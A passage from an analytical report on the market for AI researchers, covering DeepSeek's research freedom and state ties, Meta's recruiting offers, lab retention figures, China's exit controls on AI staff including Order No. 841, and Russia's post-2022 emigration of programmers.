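DeepSeek's researchers can choose many of their own problems, publish their results and move to a competitor, but they cannot safely criticise the government. Chinese rules on generative AI also require the company's products to stay within official limits on political speech. DeepSeek's chatbot, for instance, does not answer questions about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The company's first major paper listed a compliance team of seven.

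A private lab can therefore give its staff considerable scientific freedom in a state that denies them political freedom, because political restrictions rarely affect the daily work of building a model. Officials have no reason to object, for example, to a new way of compressing the data a model stores in memory. Censorship has not driven away many of the company's foreign users either. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes Western enthusiasts who dismiss or ridicule complaints about it.

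The missing freedom matters more for safety than for research. If researchers at DeepSeek believed that a state customer was misusing a model, or that the company was about to release a dangerous one, they could argue with Liang in private. Going to the press would be far riskier for them than for an engineer in California.

### Growing state interest

DeepSeek developed with little official attention until early 2025, when Liang met China's premier and then attended a meeting of leading entrepreneurs with Xi Jinping. The government has since begun to restrict foreign travel by staff at DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*.

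The state also became a shareholder in the June funding round, when a national AI fund invested about $150 million. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that the fund had at one point planned to lead the round. Liang kept control by having most investors put their money into a partnership he manages, without votes and for at least five years. Only the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights.

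DeepSeek raised a further 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion, in October. State investors supplied 27 per cent of this, up from 2 per cent in June, according to figures from The Information in Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). They included two telephone companies and an insurer. State investors have supplied about 19 per cent of all the money raised, which gives them influence over the company but not control of it.

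Government policy has most plausibly affected DeepSeek's research through the choice of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that repeated technical failures delayed the model. DeepSeek has kept working with Huawei chips, and on 1 December 2026 it published the code it uses to run its latest models on them. Liang seems to believe in Chinese self-sufficiency, and American export controls give him a commercial reason to pursue it, so it is hard to tell how much of this effort is a concession to the state.

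There is little sign so far that officials have stopped DeepSeek from publishing or told its researchers which ideas to try. Commercial pressure has changed the company more visibly. In June it announced plans to at least double every department, and in October it combined several teams into a product division and advertised urgently for product managers. It also plans to list on the Shanghai stock exchange, perhaps in 2027, and shareholders may object more than the Communist Party to the half-empty timetable that Liang describes.

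### Academic freedom and autocratic demand

Research across many countries suggests that freedom usually helps innovation. In *Academic freedom and innovation*, Audretsch, Fisch, Franzoni and colleagues (2024) combined patent records with expert ratings of academic freedom in 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation improvement in academic freedom raises patent applications by 41 per cent and citations to those patents by 29 per cent. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because governments that free their universities often open up their economies and courts at about the same time, which also encourages invention.

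In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that an authoritarian government can speed up innovation in a technology that helps it stay in power. They compared records of unrest across China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems. After protests, the authorities bought more of these systems, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software for both government and commercial customers. One likely reason is that police contracts give companies access to huge amounts of video, which they can use to train products for other buyers.

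Both findings can be true, because the patent study estimates an average over every field of technology, while *AI-tocracy* is about one product that the regime badly wanted and could supply with data. A government may discourage invention in general by punishing people who ask awkward questions, and still advance one industry by buying heavily from it. Facial recognition also suited this approach because researchers, many of them in democracies, had already worked out the basic methods, and the remaining work was largely data, engineering and sales.

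DeepSeek does not fit either study's findings well. A hedge fund paid for its early work, and its customers are mostly software developers, so police demand cannot explain its rise. Ratings of academic freedom measure conditions at universities, not inside private companies. The universities that trained DeepSeek's staff score very badly on these ratings, yet they still produced people able to build R1. Restrictions that seriously harm a historian or political scientist may harm an engineering student much less.

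But the freedom at DeepSeek depends heavily on Liang, who had his own money, his own chips and firm ideas about research. Tenure gives professors some protection when the head of their university changes, but Liang's researchers have no comparable protection if he changes his mind, loses control of the company or falls out with the government.

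## Pay offers from Meta and from Chinese companies

Meta, the owner of Facebook, disappointed users with its Llama 4 model in spring 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then began personally recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta had chips and cash but lacked people who had built the best models, so it offered them more than researchers had ever earned.

### What Meta offered

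Many of the best-known pay figures come from a competitor or from unnamed sources. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta's Andrew Bosworth told employees that the company had offered some people $100 million in total pay, not as a signing bonus. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) reports that one new recruit also denied that anyone was getting such a bonus.

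The two sides disagreed more about how the money would be paid than about the amount. Wired reported, without naming a source, that some people would receive $100 million in the first year of a longer deal. Fortune (2025) put the largest packages at up to $300 million over four years, in a mix of salary, signing bonus and shares. It also wrote that Meta's deal with Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's AI models team, was reportedly worth $200 million over several years.

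Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI to hire Alexandr Wang, who ran it, and members of his team. Wang then led Meta's new group. By the end of June, Meta had also hired four notable OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, according to another Fortune report (2025). This shows that by offering very high pay, a company can assemble a team within a few months, which is hard to do any other way.

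Competitors had to respond, and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was reviewing its pay. In China, Semafor reports, ByteDance has offered members of its AI team special share options to keep them from leaving. Google DeepMind used contracts as well as money. A third Fortune (2025) report describes clauses that kept some of its researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months. A delay that long makes researchers less valuable to their next employer, because much of what they know about the newest models is out of date by the time they start.

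### Who refused, and who left

Meta at first failed to recruit staff from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) repeats a Wired report that Meta offered several of the start-up's staff between $200 million and more than $1 billion each over several years, and none accepted. Meta disputed the report and said it had approached only a handful of people.

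TechRepublic thought the start-up's mission was the likely reason for the refusals. But staying could also have made the people who refused rich. Investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion that year, so a founding member with 1 per cent of the shares would have held $120 million on paper, with a chance of much more.

The refusals also did not last. By April 2026 Meta had reportedly hired five of the start-up's founding members, including co-founder Andrew Tulloch, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. OpenAI had hired others.

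Meta has had trouble keeping people too. Pang left for OpenAI after about seven months, during several of which OpenAI had pursued him, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *14 billion yuan can't keep him!* (2026) notes that his package depended on meeting specific targets, so he probably received only a small part of the $200 million. Tulloch's departure became public in September 2026. He had delayed it until Meta launched Muse, its new assistant and family of models, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). In October Meta parted with Virtue AI, a safety team it had recruited. A spokesperson told Gold that the arrangement had not worked out as planned (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026).

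Google had a similar experience. It paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind modern language models, along with part of his start-up's team. He left for OpenAI in June 2026 (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). Luke Metz went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI and then to Meta (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026).

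A high offer seems to buy a year or two of work from people this sought after. That may be enough, since Meta got its new models and Tulloch stayed until they were out. But each of these people also took recent tacit knowledge to the next employer, so frequent moves probably narrow the gaps between American labs. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, narrower gaps make every competitor less careful.

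### The price of being allowed to publish

These anecdotes can't show how much pay a typical researcher would give up for freedom. Comparing salaries in free and restrictive jobs doesn't show it either, because the most capable people tend to get both more money and more freedom.

Stern (1999) got round this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had more than one offer. The full sample had 166 offers to 66 people, and 123 of the offers had enough detail for the salary analysis. A person's ability is the same whichever offer they consider, so a difference in salary between their offers has to come from the jobs.

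Across the whole sample, jobs that allowed publishing paid about the same as jobs that did not. But among offers made to the same person, the jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25 per cent less. A biologist offered $80,000 by a company that did not let her publish could therefore expect about $60,000 from a similar company that did. Jobs that rewarded publication or let people continue their earlier research also tended to pay less.

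The estimate is less reliable than its fame suggests, because more than nine in ten of the offers allowed publishing and the comparison rests on perhaps a dozen that did not. When Stern left out academic jobs, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant. The comparison among companies is the relevant one for AI labs, since universities pay less for many reasons besides the freedom they offer.

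Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates how they would trade pay against publishing. Some would refuse to give up publishing for almost any amount of money. But among those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society required more pay to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money required less.

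Candidates from top institutions, and those who rated their own ability highly, wanted more pay in exchange for giving up publication. This supports Bostrom's point that openness helps most in recruiting the best young researchers. But these candidates also wanted higher pay than others when they could publish, so openness doesn't let a lab hire them cheaply. The survey measured what people said they would do, and students may feel differently when choosing between two real job offers.

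We can't infer from either result how researchers respond to offers as large as Meta's. A young biologist earning $80,000 would notice a 25% pay cut every month, but few people's lives would change much if the same cut reduced their pay from $40 million to $30 million. Researchers who are already rich can be choosy about their work, which may be why they sometimes turn down offers that almost anyone else would accept.

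Top researchers sometimes don't have to choose between money and freedom. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start his own company in London with $1.1 billion in initial funding from investors. He got both money and his own research agenda without leaving a democracy or joining a rival lab.

### Which labs keep their researchers

Zeki, whose migration data Stanford HAI used, also compared hiring and departures at ten AI companies, covering 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

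These ratios rise when a company hires faster, so they are not retention rates. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and each lose 50 in a year. If one hires 100 and the other 1,100, their ratios are 2 and 22, although they are equally good at keeping people.

Zeki also estimates that since 2022 research staff has grown by an average of 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, the departures would equal about 7 per cent of Anthropic's research staff at the start of the year and about 21 per cent of OpenAI's. This rough arithmetic suggests that fast hiring does not fully explain Anthropic's lead.

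Mission may be part of the reason. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. But staff at a fast-growing private company also have a strong financial reason to stay. If a researcher receives $4 million in shares that become hers in equal parts over four years, and their value rises fivefold in the first year, she gives up $15 million by leaving at the end of that year. A rival would have to offer that much to make up for the loss. Anthropic's shares were rising steeply in these years, so its retention figures can't be used to tell whether staff stayed out of loyalty or for the money. That will be easier to judge once most of them can sell their shares.

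DeepMind's decline has the same mix of causes. In 2025 it introduced stricter reviews of papers and a six-month embargo on some, which Zeki's researchers think weakened DeepMind's appeal. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly building products for Google. Current and former staff also mentioned cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

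Publication rules explain some departures well. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool AI systems, wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that DeepMind had changed a great deal since he joined Google in 2018. He left for Anthropic, partly out of frustration at how hard it was to publish, according to a post by Willison also titled *Career Update*. But this explanation fits most researchers less well. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic and 14 per cent went to OpenAI, and neither lab publishes much about how it builds its best models. People who cared mainly about publishing would have gone to universities, or perhaps to DeepSeek.

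### What Chinese companies pay

Chinese companies have made large offers too, but the public figures are even less reliable than those for Meta. When Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI in 2025, Chinese media guessed that his package could exceed 100 million yuan, about $14 million. Tencent called the figure a rumour but did not give another, according to The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI*. A Chinese robotics start-up has advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist, according to Semafor, but such an advertisement brings publicity even if no one is ever paid that much. Even if both figures are accurate, they are far below Meta's largest offers.

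Besides paying him, Tencent put Yao, then 28, in charge of two new departments, one for large language models and one for the computing systems they run on, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). At OpenAI he had been one researcher among many. He has said he hopes to build a long-term organisation in China devoted to AGI, NDTV reports. In July 2026 a second OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, joined Tencent to work on models that handle both images and text, according to *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* (Zheng, 2026).

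Chinese companies may only need to offer younger people a comparable job. KrASIA quotes a Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance and said it was possible to work at the frontier of AI in China too. Distrust of the American government made that choice easier.

The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that more than 30 AI researchers based in the United States had returned to China within a year, and that Chinese pay could now exceed American pay after tax and living costs. Thirty people are about 1 per cent of the roughly 2,900 China-educated conference authors at American institutions, though the newspaper probably missed some less prominent returnees.

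### A comparison of take-home pay

A single person with a salary of $1 million a year in San Francisco keeps about $530,000 after federal, Californian and payroll taxes under 2026 rules. In Beijing, where the top rate of income tax is 45 per cent, the same salary leaves about $580,000 at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, before small social insurance payments. If a comfortable life costs $150,000 a year in San Francisco and half as much in Beijing, that person would have about $380,000 left over in San Francisco and about $505,000 in Beijing.

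| Place and salary | After tax | After tax and living costs |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, $1,000,000 | $530,000 | $380,000 |
| Beijing, $1,000,000 | $580,000 | $505,000 |
| Beijing, $770,000 | $455,000 | $380,000 |
| Beijing, $500,000 | $305,000 | $230,000 |
| Beijing, $333,000 | $215,000 | $140,000 |

A Chinese employer can therefore match an American one with a salary about 23 per cent lower. But the two- or threefold difference in pay that Lizzi Lee describes would leave the researcher in Beijing worse off, with $140,000 to $230,000 compared with $380,000 in San Francisco.

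Tax breaks could change the result. Shenzhen, where Tencent has its headquarters, refunds income tax above 15 per cent to some recruits from abroad, mainly foreigners and returnees with the right to live in another country. Someone who qualified and earned $500,000 would keep $425,000, or $350,000 after the same living costs, which is nearly the San Francisco figure. So the Financial Times' claim is plausible for a returnee with a tax refund or an unusually good offer, but unlikely for most engineers.

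The comparison also leaves out shares, which make up much of the pay at American labs and have made many of their employees rich. A researcher might leave OpenAI for Beijing's lower rent if they think the company's shares have peaked, but not if they expect the shares to triple.

### Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not tax salaries, so an employer there could match the million-dollar job with about $530,000 by the same arithmetic, before any difference in living costs. Both countries have hired well-known academics. Eric Xing left Carnegie Mellon University to run Abu Dhabi's university for AI, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, took a post at a Saudi university. But no good public figures exist on what Gulf employers pay AI researchers, and the small net gains of researchers in Stanford HAI's data could come from new jobs and laboratories as much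 as from salaries. Abu Dhabi's university has also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, which suggests that some people it wants to hire will not move to the Gulf even for tax-free pay.

### The other Yao Shunyu

A second Chinese researcher named Yao Shunyu changed jobs in 2025, and people often confuse the two. They were in the same year at Tsinghua University and are friends. The one at Tencent studied computer science, while the other studied physics, took a doctorate at Stanford and joined Anthropic in October 2024. He resigned in September 2025 and moved to Google DeepMind.

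In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40 per cent of his decision to leave Anthropic to strong disagreement with its statements about China, especially a public announcement that called the country an "adversarial nation". He believed that most of his colleagues would also disagree with the phrase, but did not see how he could stay. He would not explain the other 60 per cent because it involved internal information. He also wanted experience at a second lab, and he still recommended Anthropic to physicists starting out in AI.

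Anthropic presents itself as a well-intentioned developer that wants democracies to lead, but the language it used to argue for this helped drive away someone who was working towards that lead. American labs employ many Chinese-born researchers, so others may have reacted the same way and kept quiet, or never applied. Zeki's figures do not indicate many such departures from Anthropic, but they do not separate staff by origin.

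Yao's anger did not lead him to join a Chinese company. In a later interview (machine-translated in sozai.app's *Yao Shunyu*), he said he mainly wanted to learn something different. Asked whether his friend at Tencent had tried to recruit him, he laughed and said maybe. He could move freely between American labs, so an argument with one employer did not give him a reason to leave the country.

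## China's travel controls on AI staff

The Chinese government can stop a researcher from leaving the country, while a Chinese company that wants to keep one has to outbid its rivals. For years the government has required nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned firms to get permission before going abroad. Since early 2025 it has reportedly extended this requirement to people who build AI at private companies.

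### From advice to approval

In early 2025 officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. The advice was not a formal ban, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had come, or that the United States would detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations. The fear of detention had a precedent. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, at the request of the United States, and she could not go home for almost three years.

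In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not go abroad without approval. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* relays the claim. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that nobody outside the company knew how many of its roughly 130 staff this affected, or whether DeepSeek's managers or the government initiated it. Chinese state-owned firms commonly hold their senior executives' passports, but private firms rarely do.

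Some engineers at private AI companies already had to tell the authorities about foreign trips. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that selected people now needed permission to travel abroad (the article also ran in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials had told some start-up founders, researchers and executives about the requirement, at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. They chose people more for their importance to the country than for their rank or employer, so a young engineer with a crucial skill could be on the list even if their manager was not.

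In September Bloomberg reported that the rule now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who need approval even for short trips. Officials had told several people about it and planned to add more names over time, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that to his knowledge such restrictions had not reached families before, according to HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*. But Bloomberg says relatives of nuclear scientists and state executives have long faced similar limits. Applying them to private companies is probably what is new.

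Bloomberg did not learn why officials had included families. The most likely reason is that a researcher whose spouse and children are in China will usually come back from a conference. If only the researcher needed approval, the family could move abroad first.

All these reports rely on anonymous sources. Reuters wrote in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the May report. A week later, the regulatory news service MLex wrote in *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) that it too had learned of the measures, and that they came from the Exit-Entry Administration under the Ministry of Public Security. The industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May or September, and the government has published neither the approval rule nor the list. The policy very likely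 exists, since several outlets with separate sources describe much the same one, but nobody outside the government seems to know whether it covers dozens of people or thousands.

### Manus, a company that had already left

The best-documented case involves people who had moved out of China before the authorities stopped them. Manus is an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as research or bookings with little supervision. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in 2022, launched it in March 2025, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested. That July the company moved its headquarters to Singapore. It cut its Chinese staff drastically, kept the core engineers and stopped serving customers in China, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

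Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus. People familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that the two sides had agreed on a price of more than $2 billion in about ten days (*Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots*, 2025). Chinese state media accused Manus of washing off its Chinese origins to escape supervision.

In March 2026 the authorities summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred both from leaving the country while investigating whether the sale had broken investment rules. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* summarises this account from the Financial Times. Soviet officials did something similar to Pyotr Kapitsa in 1934, when he visited from Cambridge.

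On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that the office that reviews foreign investment had prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. A Commerce Ministry spokesman said the government supported companies operating across borders as long as they followed Chinese law.

Meta was in a weak position to resist because the founders were in China. By June, it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to phase the product out, while the founders sought $1 billion towards a buyback (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August, former investors including Tencent bought Manus back for $2 billion. Benchmark did not take part, and Tencent took over its stake, becoming the largest shareholder (Caixin, *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer*,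 2026).

Manus became independent again on 1 September, and the authorities lifted the exit bans. Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September to launch the product's second version. On 8 October the company announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*. Its overseas headquarters are still in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing.

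The founders fared well. Lizzi Lee, the Asia Society researcher, told the newspaper that the higher valuation reflected Chinese investors' enthusiasm for AI, though she warned against comparing a $4 billion paper valuation with $2 billion in cash. Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, thought the affair had tied the company more closely to Beijing. A few months of exit control helped the government undo a foreign purchase and put Chinese investors in charge.

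Xiao and Ji had offices, staff and a buyer outside China, and they lost their freedom to travel because they went back when officials asked them to. Chinese founders in Singapore and elsewhere abroad now have a reason to decline such invitations, an effect the government may not have intended.

### Order No. 841

The approval list is secret, but China has also published new rules on exit bans. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued Order No. 841 on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. The newsletter Sinocism printed the Chinese text with a translation as *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Under Article 4 the authorities may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving on three grounds:

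1. The police have detained the person for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts from six months to three years after the detention ends.
2. The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. The ban again lasts from six months to three years, counted from the person's return to China.
3. The person has violated export controls, rules on importing and exporting technology, or similar regulations, in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The Commerce Ministry and other central government departments can impose this ban, and the order sets no time limit for it.

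The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the Chinese government has issued no guidance on how long technology-related travel bans may last or what counts as a danger to technological security. An engineer banned for sending restricted source code to a foreign partner would not know the latest date the ban could end, although one banned for forging a passport would.

Article 6 normally requires the authorities to tell the person in writing about the facts, reasons and legal basis for a ban, and how to challenge it. They need not do so if this could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". Some people may therefore first learn of a ban at the airport. In ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said officials define national security so broadly that people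 could easily lose even these basic protections.

The order's stated purpose is to protect travellers' lawful rights as well as national sovereignty, security and development interests. Officials said that more Chinese people were going abroad, and that criminals tricked some of them into working for gambling and telephone fraud operations. They also mentioned people who illegally transfer technology after leaving China, according to a translated question-and-answer text on Webull. The week before the order took effect, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, said the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not at ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel.

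As written, Order No. 841 supports that assurance, because it requires a violation, so working at DeepSeek is not enough for a ban. The unpublished approval rule has no such condition and applies to people because they are valuable. The order and the rule could still overlap more in future. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, including large language models, agents and chip designs. The draft covers core technology for models that are trained on sensitive data and that either have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's ten best.

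Running such a model on servers abroad would count as an export, and a manager who did so without a licence could face an exit ban of unlimited length. The draft exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain, so DeepSeek's staff would not be at risk just because the company publishes its methods. The ministry cites safety, including the danger that terrorists or criminals could use AI to attack infrastructure. That fear is reasonable, and American officials share it, but the rule would also keep commercially valuable know-how in China.

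### Leaving before the door closes

Exit controls most directly affect people who are already valuable and in China. But younger researchers can see the restrictions successful ones face, and they still have time to leave. Bloomberg wrote in May that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers.

A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose a researcher's career has two periods, and she must decide where to spend the first. Each period in China is worth 100 to her, counting pay, interesting work and being near her family. Spending the first period abroad is worth 90. By the second period she will know more about her prospects, and there is an even chance that a foreign job will then be worth 150 to her. Otherwise it will be worth less than staying in China.

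If she can always move, she will take whichever job is better in the second period, which is worth 125 on average (half of 150 plus half of 100). Starting in China gives her 100 + 125 = 225, and starting abroad gives her 90 + 125 = 215, so she stays in China at first and leaves later only if the good foreign job appears.

Now suppose that if she starts in China, officials may put her on the travel list, and that people on the list never get permission to emigrate. Being on the list reduces the average value of her second period from 125 to 100. If she starts abroad, she stays off the list and can return in the second period.

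| Chance of being on the list | Start in China | Start abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 225 | 215 |
| 20% | 220 | 215 |
| 40% | 215 | 215 |
| 60% | 210 | 215 |

If the chance of being listed is above 40 per cent, the researcher leaves at once, although she would rather have begun her career at home. The threshold is lower if officials are good at picking the people foreign labs want. If everyone they list would have had the good foreign job, the average loss from being listed is 50 instead of 25, and the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

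For the government, the outcome depends on whether researchers expect the controls. Suppose there are 100 researchers like her. With no controls, all of them start in China and 50 leave in the second period. If officials unexpectedly put 60 of them on the list after they have started, only 20 leave, half of the 40 still free to go. But if the next 100 expect the same treatment, all of them start abroad and 50 come back later. China then has 50 of them in the second period, the same number as without controls, and has lost all their work in the first. A new control may therefore look successful for several years because it catches people who had not planned for it.

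The same calculation applies to a Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home. Without controls she returns, because returning is worth 225 to her and staying is worth 215. If she is well known and expects a 90 per cent chance of being on the list, returning is worth only 202.5, so she stays. A Chinese employer would have to improve its offer by more than 12.5 to get her back. The controls therefore most deter the people China most wants, and do little to deter an average engineer from returning.

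Real researchers differ from one another far more than these imaginary ones do. Someone who values an early career at home at 130 would stay even if a place on the list were certain. The rule requires approval for travel rather than banning it, so many people may hardly notice it if officials routinely approve conferences and holidays. They would notice it more if refusals became common, or if their spouses could no longer visit relatives abroad.

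### Little evidence of either effect yet

No published figures show whether the controls are keeping people in China or driving them out. The Carnegie Endowment's figures on where China-educated researchers work date from 2025, before the approval rule, as do most of the returns from the United States that the Financial Times reported in April 2026.

A few people have moved to China since. Tian Yonglong went from OpenAI to Tencent in July 2026, two months after Bloomberg's first report, and prominent scientists in other fields kept leaving American posts for China. The controls have not stopped people from returning, but those who decided against it, such as a student who applies to Stanford instead of a Chinese company, don't appear in the news.

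The evidence that the controls keep researchers in China is no stronger. The well-known researchers who left DeepSeek all went to Chinese employers, but they may have done so because they could not emigrate or because those employers made good offers. Their moves do show that exit controls protect the country more than the company, since holding researchers' passports does not stop them from joining a domestic competitor.

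Many researchers would stay in China even without travel controls. In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China transfers to the United States and three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted, according to a Reuters report that HK01 describes. Many senior engineers left Microsoft for Chinese universities and companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. If most people want to stay, the government gains little by forbidding them to leave, and it risks frightening the minority who want the option to leave. But that minority may include a few people whose departure would hurt China a great deal.

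In October 2025, China also introduced the K visa to attract young foreign scientists and engineers. The exit bans in Order No. 841 apply only to Chinese citizens, so they pose less risk to foreign recruits than to returning Chinese ones.

### Russia after February 2022

Russia is an example of an authoritarian state that gave skilled people strong reasons to leave and mostly let them go. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many programmers left because they opposed the war, feared conscription or could no longer work with foreign clients. The government offered technology workers and companies tax breaks and other benefits to stay.

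In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) measured the departures using GitHub, a website where programmers share code. He started from a census of developers who had each made at least 100 contributions to public projects in 2019 and 2020. Of those who gave a location in February 2021, 15,543 were in Russia. Wachs checked their profiles again in June and November 2022, and did the same for developers in ten other countries in the region, from Estonia to Bulgaria.

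| Per cent of developers, November 2022 | Russia | Ten comparison countries |
|---|---|---|
| List a new country | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| Give no valid location | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| Have deleted their profile | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The people who left had averaged 418 contributions, compared with 301 for those who stayed. They made up 11.1 per cent of the developers but had made 14 per cent of the contributions. They averaged 3.6 collaborators within Russia, compared with 1.4 for those who stayed, and 43 per cent of them had worked with someone abroad, compared with 24 per cent. The United States was the most common destination, with 12 per cent, but many went to nearby countries. Arrivals from Russia and Belarus nearly doubled the number of such developers in Georgia.

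The true share who left could be well above or somewhat below 11 per cent. Many of those who removed their location may have emigrated, while some who listed a new country may have stayed in Russia and claimed to live elsewhere to keep foreign customers. Wachs also cannot separate departures in the year before the invasion from those after it. But between June and November 2022, a period in which Russia began drafting reservists, the share listing a new country rose from 7.4 to 11.1 per cent, while the share in the comparison countries rose by only half a percentage point. People seem to have left quickly once they saw a threat to their own freedom, though conscription is much worse than having to get permission to travel.

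Wachs's data are weak evidence that exit bans work in the short run. Only 4.2 per cent of Ukrainian developers listed a new country by November 2022, even though their country was the one under attack. Ukraine had forbidden most men of fighting age to leave, and most developers are men. Many also wanted to stay and defend the country, so the ban does not fully explain the low figure.

Russian officials later said that at least 100,000 IT specialists had left in 2022 and not returned, according to *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a late-2025 Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. RFE/RL (2025), a broadcaster funded by the US government, judged that higher pay and new research centres in cities such as Kazan did little to reverse the loss. The only figure specific to AI researchers is an estimate by Anna Fedosova, a technology entrepreneur who now works in Prague, that 70 to 80 per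 cent of the most talented have left. She knows the industry, but her estimate is one emigrant's impression and much less reliable than Wachs's count.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, just after many of the people who could have built a Russian competitor had left the country. A source told Mironenko, in *How Russia is losing the AI race*, that several senior members of the language-model team at Yandex, Russia's main search company, had gone abroad and that some had joined OpenAI. By late 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on a site where users compare models in Russian, and some leading Russian models were adaptations of open Chinese ones.

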